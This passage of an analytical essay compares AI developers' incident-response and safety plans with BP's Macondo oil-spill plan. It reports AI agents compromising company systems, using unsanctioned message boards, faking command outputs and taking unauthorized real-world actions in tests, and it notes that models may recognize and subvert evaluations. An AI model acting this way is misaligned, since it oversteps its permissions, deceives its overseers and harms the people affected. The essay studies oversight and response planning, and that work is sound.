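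Anthropic's early explanation of its own incidents was also narrow. According to Mowshowitz's account of Calvin's list, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", then walked the letter back. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) blames both a security failure and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones.

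### Stopping the harm at its source

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can usually stop it by shutting down the processes or cutting off their access. BP had no similarly simple way to stop the flow once the blowout preventer failed. In this respect a hosted model is more like a pipeline than a well. The MMS's formula for pipelines, which multiplied the flow rate by the time needed to detect a leak and shut the line, is therefore a better guide to the danger than its formula for blowouts.

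Detection has been slow. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, two months before the attack, and that they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after July 13. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorized access and found three incidents. It did not find a fourth, from January, until August. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

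A valve that works in a minute does little good if a leak goes unnoticed for seven months. California's law requires an AI developer's framework to describe how the company will identify and respond to critical incidents, but it does not require a timed rehearsal. Shell and its partners, by contrast, had to lower a capping stack to the seabed and pressurize it.

Some harm also continues after a shutdown. If someone steals a model's weights, or the developer publishes them, other people can run copies that the developer cannot shut down. A shutdown does not undo data theft either. Anthropic's risk report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately for roughly this reason, and the irreversible ones may have no equivalent of capping a well.

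### Where the comparison breaks down

Oil spill plans are unusually easy to judge, because barrels measure both a well's flow and what skimmers recover. AI harm has no agreed unit. A stolen password, a design for a virus and a model that hides its abilities cannot be added together, and nobody can calculate a daily rate for any of them from a physical measurement such as reservoir pressure. BP's planners ignored a simple calculation of how much oil a skimmer would encounter. Because AI developers have no comparable calculation, vagueness in their plans is weaker evidence of carelessness.

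Testing is also less reliable for AI because a model, unlike a skimmer, may recognize a test and behave differently. MIRI makes this point about systems that can subvert their own assessment, and Anthropic lists unnoticed awareness of testing among the limitations of its report. In OpenAI's case, more than 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained command outputs that agents had deliberately faked. All the fakes the investigators saw were crude trials, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Still, requiring tests will achieve less for AI than it did for capping stacks, where physical tests solved much of the problem.

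It is also hard to judge a plan's safeguards from tests run with them off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses trials by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the filters that protect Anthropic's general-release models were off. The result is alarming as a measure of how the model behaves, but it doesn't show whether those filters would have stopped it, so it would be unfair to count it as a failure of the safeguards in the plan.

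AI developers are much more open than the oil companies were. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with disclosing problems it could have kept quiet, such as agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. If an oil company had written as frankly about its skimmers, it would have had trouble using its plan to reassure anyone. This frankness makes it harder to dismiss the better AI risk reports as fantasy documents, although the evidence comes disproportionately from companies that chose to be open.

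The documents also have different purposes. BP's spill plan covered the response to a blowout, while AI safety frameworks are mostly about preventing a disaster. Their closest equivalents in offshore drilling are the well design and the blowout preventer. The failure of a cleanup plan is poor evidence about whether a prevention plan will work. It is better evidence about the less detailed parts of the AI documents, which cover what a company would do after a model had caused serious harm.

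Finally, Macondo is one case, and people study it because the plan failed. If only one disaster plan in ten would fail badly, and 20 such plans faced a disaster, the chance of at least one bad failure would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. A famous failure is therefore likely even if most plans work. The other four companies' plans add little evidence, because they were near copies of BP's and no blowout of that size tested them. To estimate how often such plans fail, researchers would need a sample of disasters chosen without regard to how the response went, including those that nobody remembers because the response went well.
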